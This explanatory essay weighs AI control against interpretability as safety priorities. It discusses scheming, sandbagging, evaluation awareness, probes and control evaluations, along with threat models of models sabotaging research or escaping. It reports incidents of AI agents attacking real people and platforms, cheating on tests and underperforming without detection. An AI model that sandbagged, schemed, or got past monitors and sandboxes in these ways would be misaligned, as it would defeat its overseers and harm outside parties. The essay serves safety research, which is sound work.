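# AI control and interpretability as rival research priorities

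## What scheming, AI control and interpretability mean

AI control and interpretability are two branches of AI safety research. Control researchers design safeguards that should hold even if an AI system is secretly working against the people who run it. Interpretability researchers look inside the system to find out what it represents and why it acts as it does. Both matter to a company that wants to use a capable model to write its research code but cannot tell whether the model is working against the company.

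Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research group Redwood Research, described a large version of this case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He imagines perhaps 100,000 copies of one model inside an AI company, each running about 15 times faster than a person. Together they do almost all the work that human researchers used to do. The copies need permissions that no company would give a stranger, such as changing the code base and running experiments on the company's models. A disloyal model with those permissions could take over machines in the data centre, copy itself out of the company or sabotage the research. Doing slightly poor work for months would be enough to sabotage it.

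The company can ask "does the model want to harm us?" or "could it, if it wanted to?" "Want" here is shorthand for whatever in the network steers the model's behaviour, and neither question depends on machines having desires in the human sense. Answering the first question requires evidence about the model's aims, which nobody can observe directly, while the second requires evidence about the model's skills and the company's own locks, logs and reviewers.

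### Scheming, and why good behaviour does not rule it out

A model is misaligned when its goals differ from what its developers or users intend. A misaligned model is scheming when it hides its aims and acts strategically to gain power or escape correction later. Usage varies a little. Redwood Research's essay *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* reserves the word for models that choose actions to maximise their chance of eventually seizing power, and treats the older term "deceptive alignment" as nearly equivalent. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for incidents outside the laboratory, counts any covert misalignment as scheming.

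A lot of bad behaviour fits neither definition. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a prototype monitor that Google has used to review a million tasks by coding agents. Most of the flagged events showed no adversarial intent. Often the agent had misread its instructions or was overeager to finish the task.

If good behaviour under observation earns a model more freedom later, a competent schemer has a reason to pass tests and may give the same answers as an aligned model. Redwood Research concludes that no observed behaviour can establish whether a model is aligned, because the model may be behaving that way to look aligned. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares testing for deceit through conversation to asking people whether they are terrorists, where the answers may be informative but nobody should rely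 on them. Redwood, a leading control group, and Amodei, a leading advocate of interpretability, therefore start from the same premise but differ over what to do about it.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run an experiment that resembles the company's problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company: OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Another model simulated the users and the computer system's responses. The tasks included writing training data and choosing monitors, and each gave the model a chance to secretly do bad work on safety research. In some runs the research was on the tested model itself, which might have given it a motive to do so.

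Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but people reviewed a sample of them and found only false alarms. The researchers warn that they still might not catch a model inclined to sabotage, since it might act only when highly confident that nobody would notice, or wait for some other trigger.

Another complication was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered without written reasoning and in 36.3% when it reasoned first. For the pre-release Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Given ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely tell the simulation from logs of real use, and the best of them was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests to every model. Souly and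 colleagues point out that some of this may be unavoidable, because companies probably do not yet give models such risky tasks.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts experiments by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which interventions to remove this awareness reliably increased misbehaviour. A clean test record is therefore some evidence that a model will behave well, though probably weaker evidence the better the model is at spotting tests.

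### Two lines of defence

Redwood Research distinguishes two ways to prevent a catastrophe caused by a scheming model. Alignment means making sure that the model is not scheming, and AI control means making sure that the outcome is acceptable even if it is. Many researchers use "aligned" loosely for any system that is safe and useful. Redwood objects because this usage suggests that a company relying on control can relax, even though it has to stay vigilant.

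The risk that a schemer succeeds is the chance that the model is scheming multiplied by the chance that a scheming model would get past the safeguards. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that he would be surprised if developers could get their estimate of scheming below 5% before AI systems take over most AI research. If the chance of scheming is 5% and the safeguards would stop 90% of schemers (an invented number), the combined risk is 0.5%. This calculation works only if the 90% refers to models that are trying to get past the safeguards. A good record of catching honest mistakes would not justify that figure.

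In control research, an untrusted model is one capable enough that its developer cannot rule out scheming. A control evaluation tests whether such a model could defeat its safeguards if it tried. A red team plays the attacker and searches for ways to cause an unacceptable outcome, and the developer estimates how often they would succeed. The result can go into a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe to use in a stated setting. Control evaluations appeal partly because a model's abilities are easier to measure than its aims. Redwood also counts catching a model scheming as a success, because a company with proof is much more likely to stop and fix the problem.

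The nearest everyday comparison is corporate security, where a large firm assumes that a few of its employees are spies and limits the damage any one of them can do. Shlegeris thinks AI control is harder than this in one way and easier in another. Probably fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so a second employee can check the first, whereas the copies of a single model are probably all scheming or all innocent. But human spies can go home and talk to their handlers, while an AI company controls nearly everything that reaches its model and can test it with staged temptations for longer than any human career. *AI Integrity* (2026) takes its comparison from network security instead, where "zero trust" means that no user earns permanent trust by passing one check. Likewise, a model that does well before release is still monitored afterwards.

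Alignment is still needed alongside control. Redwood wants companies to have both defences. It claims that control can work for early transformatively useful AI, meaning the first AI that can substantially reduce the risk from later AI, for instance by speeding up safety research. It expects control without alignment to fail for systems far beyond human ability. Google DeepMind gives alignment its traditional priority over control. Shah and Flynn call alignment a primary defence and add control in case alignment is imperfect. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's safety and alignment team, described control in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) as a way to limit harm if the first line of defence fails.

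UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report states that nobody can currently guarantee that highly capable systems will act as people intend. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) against real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the episode as a failure of alignment, but describes alignment as only one measure against such behaviour. The institute's response also included work on monitoring and on sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated environment.

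### What there is to read in a model

A language model is a very large calculation. Its parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. When a user sends text, the network converts it into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which uses its parameters to transform the previous layer's output. These intermediate results are called activations. Roughly speaking, the parameters hold what the model has learned, and the activations hold what it is computing for the current text. Together they are called the model's internals. A developer can record all of them, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

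Interpretability research uses a model's internals to understand what the model represents and why it acts as it does. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can take the network apart and ask what each piece does, or they can start from a human concept and look for where the network represents it.

A probe, which belongs to the concept-first approach, is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as deception. The researcher collects texts labelled honest or deceptive, runs the model on them, records the activations at some layer and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the simplest version, the classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. It can then score new activations while the model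 runs, using very little extra computation. A high score shows that the activations resemble those from the deceptive examples, but it doesn't establish that the model is deceiving anyone.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is part of the model's output, and it can misrepresent the computation that led to the answer. In *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control*, a public conversation between Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, Nanda was unsure whether reading a chain of thought is more like reading someone's thoughts or reading the notes a plotter writes down. He thinks monitoring it is useful anyway, because a single pass through the model's layers allows only a limited number of steps, so a model working on a long problem has to put its intermediate results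 somewhere, and the text is the easiest place.

A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, apart from ordinary training, which alters the parameters but doesn't require developers to understand them. Reading the chain of thought is therefore a black-box method, and so are several measures that UK AISI's *Why we're working on white box control* lists, such as having a weaker model monitor a stronger one or checking the code that a model writes for hidden weaknesses. White-box control uses the model's internals, whether researchers only observe the activations or also change them.

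Sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, shows most clearly why UK AISI wants white-box methods. A model that fails a test on purpose can look exactly like one that made an honest mistake, even to someone who reads its whole chain of thought. Nanda warns against choosing a white-box method merely because it feels more robust. He argues that if it is more robust, experiments should be able to show that.

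### Who the camps are

Redwood Research is the group most closely identified with control, and the control evaluations it first proposed excluded model internals. Anthropic, by contrast, has made interpretability central to its work since its founding. Amodei wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI that would very probably reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, and he says the company aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) why the team had turned from complete reverse-engineering towards practical safety tasks.

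UK AISI works on both control and interpretability. According to its job advertisement *Sub Team Lead*, its Control Red Team stress-tests safeguards in partnership with AI companies and collaborates with Redwood, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In another advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, UK AISI seeks people to use probes and similar tools to detect misalignment that behavioural tests miss.

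"Camps" is a loose word, because many researchers belong to both. Clymer works on white-box projects at Redwood. By Nanda's account, Shlegeris worked on interpretability until he lost faith in it and took up control. Joseph Bloom co-wrote both the review by Sharkey and colleagues and *White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), which reported the institute's early experiments on sandbagging. In Google DeepMind's plan for controlling its own agents, Shah and Flynn acknowledged Shlegeris and his Redwood colleague Ryan Greenblatt.

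Advocates of control and interpretability disagree mostly about timing. Amodei would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, but worries that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Redwood judged control much more tractable than interpretability for reducing the risk from scheming models over an eight-year period. Neither side says that models' internals are useless, but they disagree about whether safety should wait until researchers can read them.

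## Why control research judges safety by what a model can do

Control researchers think that developers can make a case for safety before anyone can read a model's internals. Greenblatt and Shlegeris set out the reasoning for Redwood Research in January 2024. In numbered form it goes roughly like this:

1. A scheming model can fake any behaviour that would count as evidence of alignment.
2. Whether the model can defeat a given set of safeguards depends on its capabilities.
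3. People who try hard to make the safeguards fail can test those capabilities.
4. So a developer can argue that a model is safe to use without knowing its goals.

The conclusion rests on the two claims about capability. The claim about faking explains why researchers would judge safety by capability at all, because if good behaviour could prove alignment, developers could just watch how the model behaves.

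OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, gives a good example of the faking problem. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. An aligned model would produce Astra's record, but so would a scheming model that recognised the bait. Sol's result is easier to interpret, since a model has little reason to fake misconduct.

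Control research judges safety by what a model can do because a model can't use a skill it lacks, whatever its goals are. If a company has people read all the code a model writes, a scheming model gets past them only if it can write a flaw that they miss. The company could instead train the model to be honest about small things and hope that it will be honest about large ones too, but that depends on how the model generalises from its training, and nobody knows how a scheming model would generalise. Greenblatt and Shlegeris set aside methods that read a model's internals for much the same reason.

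The proposed control evaluation extends an older kind of test. The research group METR had already investigated whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could copy themselves and survive without human help. A model that can't do anything dangerous needs no safeguards, but such a test gives a company no guidance once a model looks dangerous. The control evaluation fills that gap by testing the model together with its safeguards. The red team plans an attack and trains the model on the tasks the plan requires.

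A failed attack is reassuring only if the red team is at least as good at finding attacks as the model would be. Redwood Research thinks this is achievable for the first transformatively useful models. The red team can think for weeks with colleagues and AI assistants, and it knows the safeguards in detail. It can also retry after a failed attack, while a model whose attack fails in real use may get caught.

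### Planning for disloyal employees

Corporate security teams already argue this way. They list the groups that might attack the company, including outsiders, customers, contractors and staff, and consider what resources each would have. They then argue that even if each group used its best available strategy, certain things would stay true, for example that a model's parameters would never leave the company's servers. It is easier to judge whether the company could withstand a few disloyal employees than to guarantee that it has none.

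Greenblatt and Shlegeris mention the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which protects enormous holdings that many people would like to steal. Companies like this continually look for their own weaknesses and fix them. An AI company would have some advantages over Coinbase. It can limit its model's time to prepare and may need to catch the model only once, whereas a thief can spend months preparing and, after failing, try again from a new internet address. Redwood Research still expects AI control to be harder overall. It guesses that once AI has doubled the speed of a company's work, control might take 10% of the company's resources.

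Redwood's Greenblatt and Shlegeris know of only one way to rule out scheming with confidence, which is to show that the model is too weak for it. They thought GPT-4 was obviously too weak, because it couldn't come up with sneaky plans or carry them out. They treat any model that does well enough on tests of the abilities needed for scheming as untrusted, however well it behaves.

The weak models can help guard the strong ones. A company can have GPT-4 check a stronger model's work for obvious misbehavior, since GPT-4 might make mistakes but wouldn't collude with the stronger model. Greenblatt and Shlegeris call this a central assumption and say they would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were secretly colluding. Relying on weaker checkers also limits how long control can last, because people and trusted models improve slowly, if at all, and can't check the strongest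 models' work once those models get too far ahead.

Redwood Research aims to ensure that a scheming model won't cause a catastrophe before the company using it catches it. A control evaluation can therefore end well if the model does no serious harm, or if it tries to and gets caught. Catching the model makes the company more likely to stop using it, lets the company investigate with tests that made no sense before, and is evidence against the model's other copies.

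This works best against what Shlegeris, talking to 80,000 Hours, calls acute problems, such as an attempt to hack the data centre. Models would rarely attempt these, but anyone who looked closely at a single case would see that it was deliberate. Chronic problems, such as months of slightly bad research, include no single act that would be as revealing.

Catching a scheming model also helps only if the company acts on it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think the company should very likely shut the model down, at least for a while. Shlegeris has since become much more pessimistic about how many precautions companies will have the time or desire to take. OpenAI's response to an incident in July 2026 is a loose guide to what a company might do. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, though the attack was not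 a confirmed case of scheming.

### Measuring a model that may hold back

A model that can fake good behaviour can presumably fake incompetence too. If it deliberately underperforms during a control evaluation, the safeguards will look stronger than they are. The claim that people can test capability is therefore the weakest premise in the argument.

Redwood Research's main answer is to train the model on the dangerous task, or on a harmless task that needs the same skills, instead of only asking it to try. Training adjusts the parameters towards success, so a sandbagging model would have to resist the training. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think this would be difficult for a model that can do little reasoning outside the text it writes. They also suggest that researchers could estimate a skill indirectly, by extrapolating from smaller models or by training the model on something clearly easier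 than the real attack. If it can't learn the easier task, it probably can't carry out the attack.

They don't claim this solves the problem. If a control evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe below 1% given that the model is scheming, they think the true figure is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself could be wrong. They base this range on judgement rather than data. Suppose the chance of scheming is 5%, the level Shlegeris doubts developers can get below. Taken at face value, the evaluation then implies an overall risk of less than 0.05%. Using their higher estimate, the risk is between 0.25% and 1%.

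If the discount is about right, reducing a measured risk from 1% to 0.1% achieves little, since most of the remaining danger comes from mistakes in the measurement. A developer who wants the overall risk to be much lower can't rely only on what the model is able to do, and also needs evidence that it is unlikely to be scheming. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept this and say that experiments on the likelihood of scheming could be quite useful.

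Evidence from 2026 gives some reason to keep the discount large. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when Astra was instructed to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and its chain of thought was less revealing than its predecessor's. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions without being told to. That is good news about alignment, but control arguments can't rely on it because they assume the worst about a model's inclinations. Undetected underperformance doesn't refute Redwood's answer, since researchers can train a model to do its best without having to detect when it holds back. But the less revealing chain of thought does make written reasoning a less dependable source of warning.

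Tests can also understate a model's ability when it isn't holding back. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI measures hacking skill by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost always completed the longest tasks, even though the institute had limited how much text they could process. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate a figure for their skill. A safety argument needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but a test the model passes easily provides only a lower bound.

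The tests can be dangerous too. In 2024, Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought that evaluations could be much safer than ordinary use, partly because harmless tasks can often stand in for harmful ones. UK AISI later had to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents took sustained action against real people during a test. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. By 1 October 2026 it had tightened that access and added live monitoring, and it was able to resume most of the work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Developers can reduce this danger, but making a test more realistic can make it less safe.

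### The bet on which abilities come first

Since control won't work for arbitrarily powerful AI, Greenblatt and Shlegeris need it to work for long enough to be useful. They described what that means with three thresholds of capability:

- A very dangerous model could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, if nobody took countermeasures.
- A transformatively useful model could substantially reduce the risk from later models, probably by speeding up research and similar work by a large factor, perhaps 30.
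- An uncontrollable model is so good at evading safeguards or sabotaging control evaluations that nobody can feasibly control it. It could still be safe if it were aligned.

Redwood Research is betting that companies will build models that are both very dangerous and transformatively useful before they build uncontrollable ones. In between, a company could use its models, under safeguards, to work on better safety methods. Shlegeris described this period to 80,000 Hours as an intermediate zone, in which models could cause a catastrophe without precautions, but precautions might still work. He thinks earlier researchers paid little attention to this period because advanced AI seemed far away, which made it natural to think about the eventual superhuman systems instead.

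The first two thresholds probably come close together because they require similar skills. A model that can greatly speed up safety research has to make complicated plans, write software and understand its own situation. The same skills would help it survive outside the company and gain influence.

The gap before the third threshold is harder to defend. Greenblatt and Shlegeris say that control would probably fail against a model that was "qualitatively wildly superhuman" at the wrong skill. They mean that a team of people with good tools couldn't understand what the model had done, or couldn't do it themselves, even given months. Most skills at this level, such as playing Go, would be harmless. Greenblatt and Shlegeris worry about hacking, persuasion and the manipulation of scientific results or arguments. If a model were this good at hacking, reviewers couldn't tell whether its code was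 safe and the red team couldn't estimate what it might do.

They expect useful models to arrive first for several reasons. A company doesn't need wildly superhuman AI to transform its research, because huge numbers of fast, cheap copies at about the level of a top human scientist would probably be enough. It also doesn't need to train those copies specially in hacking, and they expect hacking skill to rise roughly in line with general ability without such training. They admit that this expectation is based on a small number of past models and list it among their main uncertainties.

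For models without such extreme skill, the argument is less formal. Greenblatt and Shlegeris found conditions under which a model could defeat each safeguard they considered. But after working through many cases, they concluded that it would be very hard for a model to beat all the safeguards a careful company could afford.

Even if they win the bet, Redwood Research thinks the useful period could easily last only six months or a year if companies build as fast as they can. Suppose safety research needs another 30 years at the normal pace, and a company needs three months to set up its safeguards. With a model that speeds up research 30 times, the whole job would take a year and three months. A model that speeds it up 3,000 times would do the research in a few days, but setup would still take three months. The far more dangerous model would save only about a year, so Greenblatt and Shlegeris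 see little reason to rush towards it.

### Hacking ability in 2026

AI models have quickly become better at hacking since they wrote. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI compared the February figure with METR's results for general software tasks, which implied a doubling every 4.2 months. The similarity supports Redwood's expectation that hacking would improve in step with related skills. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both of AISI's estimated trends and may have broken this pattern, but AISI couldn't tell whether they had started a faster trend.

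On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, a level of cyber capability above the High rating of its earlier models. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, the first time it had rated any model Critical. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI reported that in expert-led tests Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them.

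Critical and uncontrollable are different standards. OpenAI's definition of Critical is about working alone against strong defences, while Redwood's concern is with feats that a skilled human team couldn't match or understand in months. Human experts also find unknown flaws in browsers. The security company Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, found a sharp improvement but also clear limits. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

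A harder test followed in December, using Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI had built with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times out of 11 and GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times out of 12. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the models solved it the first time it was used. UK AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

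The models also worked in a way that the institute hadn't seen on its earlier networks. They formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. As one of Redwood's fallback plans, Greenblatt and Shlegeris had suggested that if models learned about software flaws by reading the world's code, a company could write new software and keep most of its models from seeing it. That would probably help less against a model that can investigate an unfamiliar system by experiment.

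Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be in a well-guarded company. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and, through a set-up mistake, let them start further inside the network than it intended. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to intrusions. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Help Net Security reported that he also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

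The absence of defenders matters a lot for the bet because control depends on them. At a careful AI company, other models would check a model's actions, people would investigate the most suspicious ones, and the model could lose everything if caught. Zero Energy shows that Astra can get through strong security when nobody is watching. Redwood could also reply that a model that does expert work quickly is less of a problem than one whose work no expert can follow, since Greenblatt and Shlegeris think superhuman speed alone may be manageable.

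The bet is therefore still undecided, but it looks riskier than it did in January 2024. Redwood loses only if a model can defeat careful safeguards before any model can transform safety research. Cyber tests measure only hacking ability, but they show that one OpenAI model failed on a hardened network and the next succeeded completely, in one of the skills that Greenblatt and Shlegeris worried about most. Safeguards that were good enough for Sol may not be enough for Astra, so a company would have to repeat its control evaluation for each new model.

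The period for using controlled models may be shorter too. Redwood Research expected other developers to create large risks of their own one to three years after the leading developers reached transformatively useful AI. Haigh cited UK AISI's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the leaders. He expects open models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. The two estimates measure different things, and a model that is good at hacking is not necessarily transformatively useful. But if less careful groups could soon run similar models without safeguards, a careful company would have less time to benefit from its controlled ones.

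In early December the US National Security Agency called discoveries by leading AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to the systems that protect important information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. An AI discovery that broke widely used encryption would be closer to Redwood's idea of a wildly superhuman skill than solving a test network is, because experts have spent decades attacking that encryption. But the agency described a threat from the two technologies together, so its warning doesn't establish that any model has reached that level.

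A network with alert defenders would test the bet better. In May, AISI said it was adding active defences to its simulations, and it has since planned a version of Zero Energy with better isolation and separate starting points inside and outside the network. The most useful result for Redwood would be how often a model succeeds before anyone catches it.

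## Why the first control arguments left out model internals, and what changed

An estimate of how often a model would get past a company's defences depends on which defences the evaluator counts. People who review the code the model writes count, as do weaker models that check its work. Redwood Research's original control evaluations gave no credit to probes on the model's activations, though these might also catch it. Redwood has since changed its mind about part of that decision, for reasons that have little to do with how well probes work.

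### The exclusion rule

In 2024 Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed that control evaluations should reject any technique that would fail on some model the red team could build. The red team is allowed to retrain the company's model, so it can produce versions with unusual internals. If one of those versions gets past a safeguard, the company can't rely on that safeguard, even if its own model probably works differently.

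Human review can pass this test, because changing a model's goals doesn't give it the skill to hide a flaw from the reviewers. Techniques that rely on internals nearly always fail it, because a network can do the same job in many ways and the red team needs only one that the technique doesn't detect.

Redwood Research illustrates the rule with a "coup probe", a probe that flags dangerous actions. To make the training examples, a researcher takes chatbot conversations and writes appalling replies as the model, at points where it would have behaved well.

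Nobody has a collection of real AI coups to train the probe on, so writing the bad replies by hand provides a substitute. But it's hard to know what the probe has learned from them. The replies are all dangerous, but they may also share other features, such as being text the model wouldn't have written. A probe that had learned to detect such text could do well on the training examples and still miss a real scheming model, which writes its dangerous actions itself.

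Whether the probe works depends on how a scheming model represents danger. If "this action is dangerous" stands out in its activations, the probe will probably detect it. But a schemer might also represent things that an honest model doesn't, such as how an action serves its long-term aims, and the probe could detect one of those instead. To count the probe in its control argument, a company would have to estimate how likely a scheming version of its model is to represent danger in a way the probe would detect.

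A hypothetical example shows how much that estimate matters. Suppose the red team's best attack gets past human reviewers 2% of the time. A probe that works on schemers would catch 90% of the attacks that reviewers miss, cutting the attack's success rate to 0.2%, while a probe that doesn't work would catch none and leave the rate at 2%. A company that gives the probe a 50% chance of working would expect a rate of 1.1%. Under the exclusion rule, the company would treat that chance as zero and use 2%.

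Greenblatt and Shlegeris chose zero because they couldn't think of an experiment that would make them confident in any other number. A company can test its probe on models it has trained to misbehave, but a model that started scheming on its own might represent danger differently. They thought researchers would need to understand networks much better, or catch a naturally occurring schemer, before trusting such a probe. Until then, a company would be relying on general impressions of how networks tend to represent things.

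### Experiments that a schemer might distort

Greenblatt and Shlegeris also worried that a scheming model might interfere with research on itself. They imagine a researcher testing whether training a model to be honest about some things also makes it honest about its misdeeds. The researcher trains the model to misbehave in certain situations, trains it to be honest on a separate set of questions, and then asks about the misbehaviour. If the model confesses, honesty training seems to generalise, but a model that was scheming from the start might confess so that the researcher will trust a technique that won't work when it matters.

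For this to happen, the model would need fine control over what it learns from its own training, which sounds far-fetched. Greenblatt and Shlegeris answer that anyone who assumes a model is scheming has already assumed it has that kind of control, because its hidden aims have survived a lot of training that rewarded good behaviour. This seems too quick, because a model might keep a hidden aim simply because nothing in training put pressure on it, and that wouldn't mean it could choose what to learn from new examples.

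The worry that a model could steer its training in the honesty experiment need not extend to Redwood's answer to sandbagging, which is to train the model on the dangerous task. Redwood assumes that training works on the examples it includes and tries to assume nothing about behaviour elsewhere. Training on the dangerous task corrects every poor attempt, whereas nothing in the honesty experiment corrects the model's answers about its misdeeds, so it can answer either way.

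None of this applies to models that merely cut corners or misread their instructions, because they have no reason to spoil an experiment. Redwood Research therefore thinks methods based on internals are much easier to test on these problems, and probably more useful there than against scheming.

### The safety that the evaluation misses

Greenblatt and Shlegeris also left out internals because they wanted a plan that companies could carry out with existing science, and they thought companies might need one soon. They knew of no research programme that was overwhelmingly likely to make control unnecessary, and found it plausible that even ten more years of research wouldn't produce one. A plain baseline would also help researchers choose projects, since they could look for its weaknesses and work on those. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accepted that nobody would need control if interpretability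 became good enough to establish safety with confidence.

A cautious evaluation like this leaves out some real safety. Redwood Research calls the control that a company can confidently assess "measurable control." "Safety-in-practice" is the protection from scheming that the company actually has, including whatever its probes contribute and the possibility that the model isn't scheming at all. In the invented example, the measured failure rate is 2%, but the true rate might be 0.2%, and the company has no good way to find out.

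Greenblatt and Shlegeris took ordinary safety training and a coup probe as their baseline. They thought that, without major scientific advances, any method that made a company much safer than this baseline would probably also improve its score in a black-box evaluation. They never advised companies against using probes, and in a footnote they singled out classifiers trained on examples of very bad actions as promising for reasons that their own evaluations couldn't assess. They considered these classifiers clearly more promising than the next candidate, a search that uses the network's own mathematics to find inputs that make it misbehave.

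This was a judgement about how fast the science would advance, and they said they might argue for it at more length later. It also has a fairly large exception. The baseline already includes a probe, so the better that probe works, the wider the gap between measured and real safety could be, even if nobody invents anything else.

### An objection about access

One commenter on the 2024 essay objected that the case for black-box evaluations didn't follow from its premises. The essay showed that a mistaken reading of a model's internals could be dangerous, but that is a reason to avoid internals altogether only if good readings are very unlikely, which the essay seemed to assume. The commenter added that, besides interpretability, evaluators with access to internals can search systematically for inputs that cause bad behaviour, change the activations directly or retrain the model. If two equally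 competent teams were checking the same property of a model, the commenter would bet on the team with more access.

Redwood replied with a narrower claim. It said that evaluators should certainly use these tools to look for signs of misalignment, but that a company's argument that its model is under control shouldn't depend on assumptions about the model's internals, at least with current technology. Redwood allowed one such assumption, that ordinary training is reasonably efficient, meaning that a model trained on labelled examples soon does about as well on them as it can. The red team needs this assumption because it trains models too.

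The commenter accepted the clarification. "Black-box" had been a slightly misleading name, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris retitled the appendix that explained it. They also added a footnote saying they meant only evaluations that are cautious about a model's internal structure and how it generalises.

In the narrower version, finding a problem is much stronger evidence than finding nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of scheming, and that a search of its internals detects 10% of scheming models and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the search finds something, the chance of scheming rises to about 34%, but if it finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.6%. So even a poor search is worth running, but a clean result is reassuring only if the search detects most scheming models, and nobody can establish that without testing it on some scheming models.

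### Control as a goal and as a method

Redwood's change of view came out in an online discussion that Mark Xu started. Xu, who spent most of his time on an alignment agenda, urged alignment researchers to think hard about moving to control. He listed interpretability among the kinds of research useful for both alignment and control.

In a reply collected in *All of Erik Jenner's Comments + Replies*, Jenner pointed out that people were using "control" for two ideas. One is the goal of making sure that things turn out acceptably even if the AI isn't aligned. The other is a method for reaching that goal by assuming close to the worst about how a network represents things and generalises. In practice, the method leads researchers to black-box techniques. Jenner liked the method and thought it was arguably the most promising, but admitted that he had sometimes confused it with the goal.

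This distinction matters a lot for interpretability. A probe that catches a scheming model serves the goal of control just as a human reviewer does, and it is excluded only if control is defined by its method. But one of the main arguments for working on control is that it's more tractable than alignment, and Jenner thought this argument was significantly weaker for control techniques that use internals. Someone who moves from alignment research to building probes for control may still face the same hard problems.

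In the discussion under Xu's post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to dividing research topics into alignment and control. He thought most topics, including interpretability, help with both. In his view, existing control work stood out because it was unusually concrete about threats and tried to provide assurance by assuming the worst. Greenblatt agreed that sorting research topics wasn't very productive. He preferred to sort the reasons for thinking that a company is safe, which are roughly that the AI couldn't do serious harm without someone catching it, or that it wouldn't try. Interpretability could support either.

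Shlegeris agreed with Jenner. He regretted that Redwood had focused so much on worst-case assumptions, and he was excited about work on white-box control, some of which was already under way. Redwood had preferred black-box methods because it was much more obvious how to build a clear and conservative safety case from them. He now thought that "in hindsight this was a mistake", since companies probably wouldn't make clear or conservative arguments before using their models.

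Shlegeris had changed his forecast of how companies would behave. The technical argument for the exclusion rule was no stronger or weaker than before, and he didn't claim that anyone had discovered how scheming models represent danger or that probes had become more reliable.

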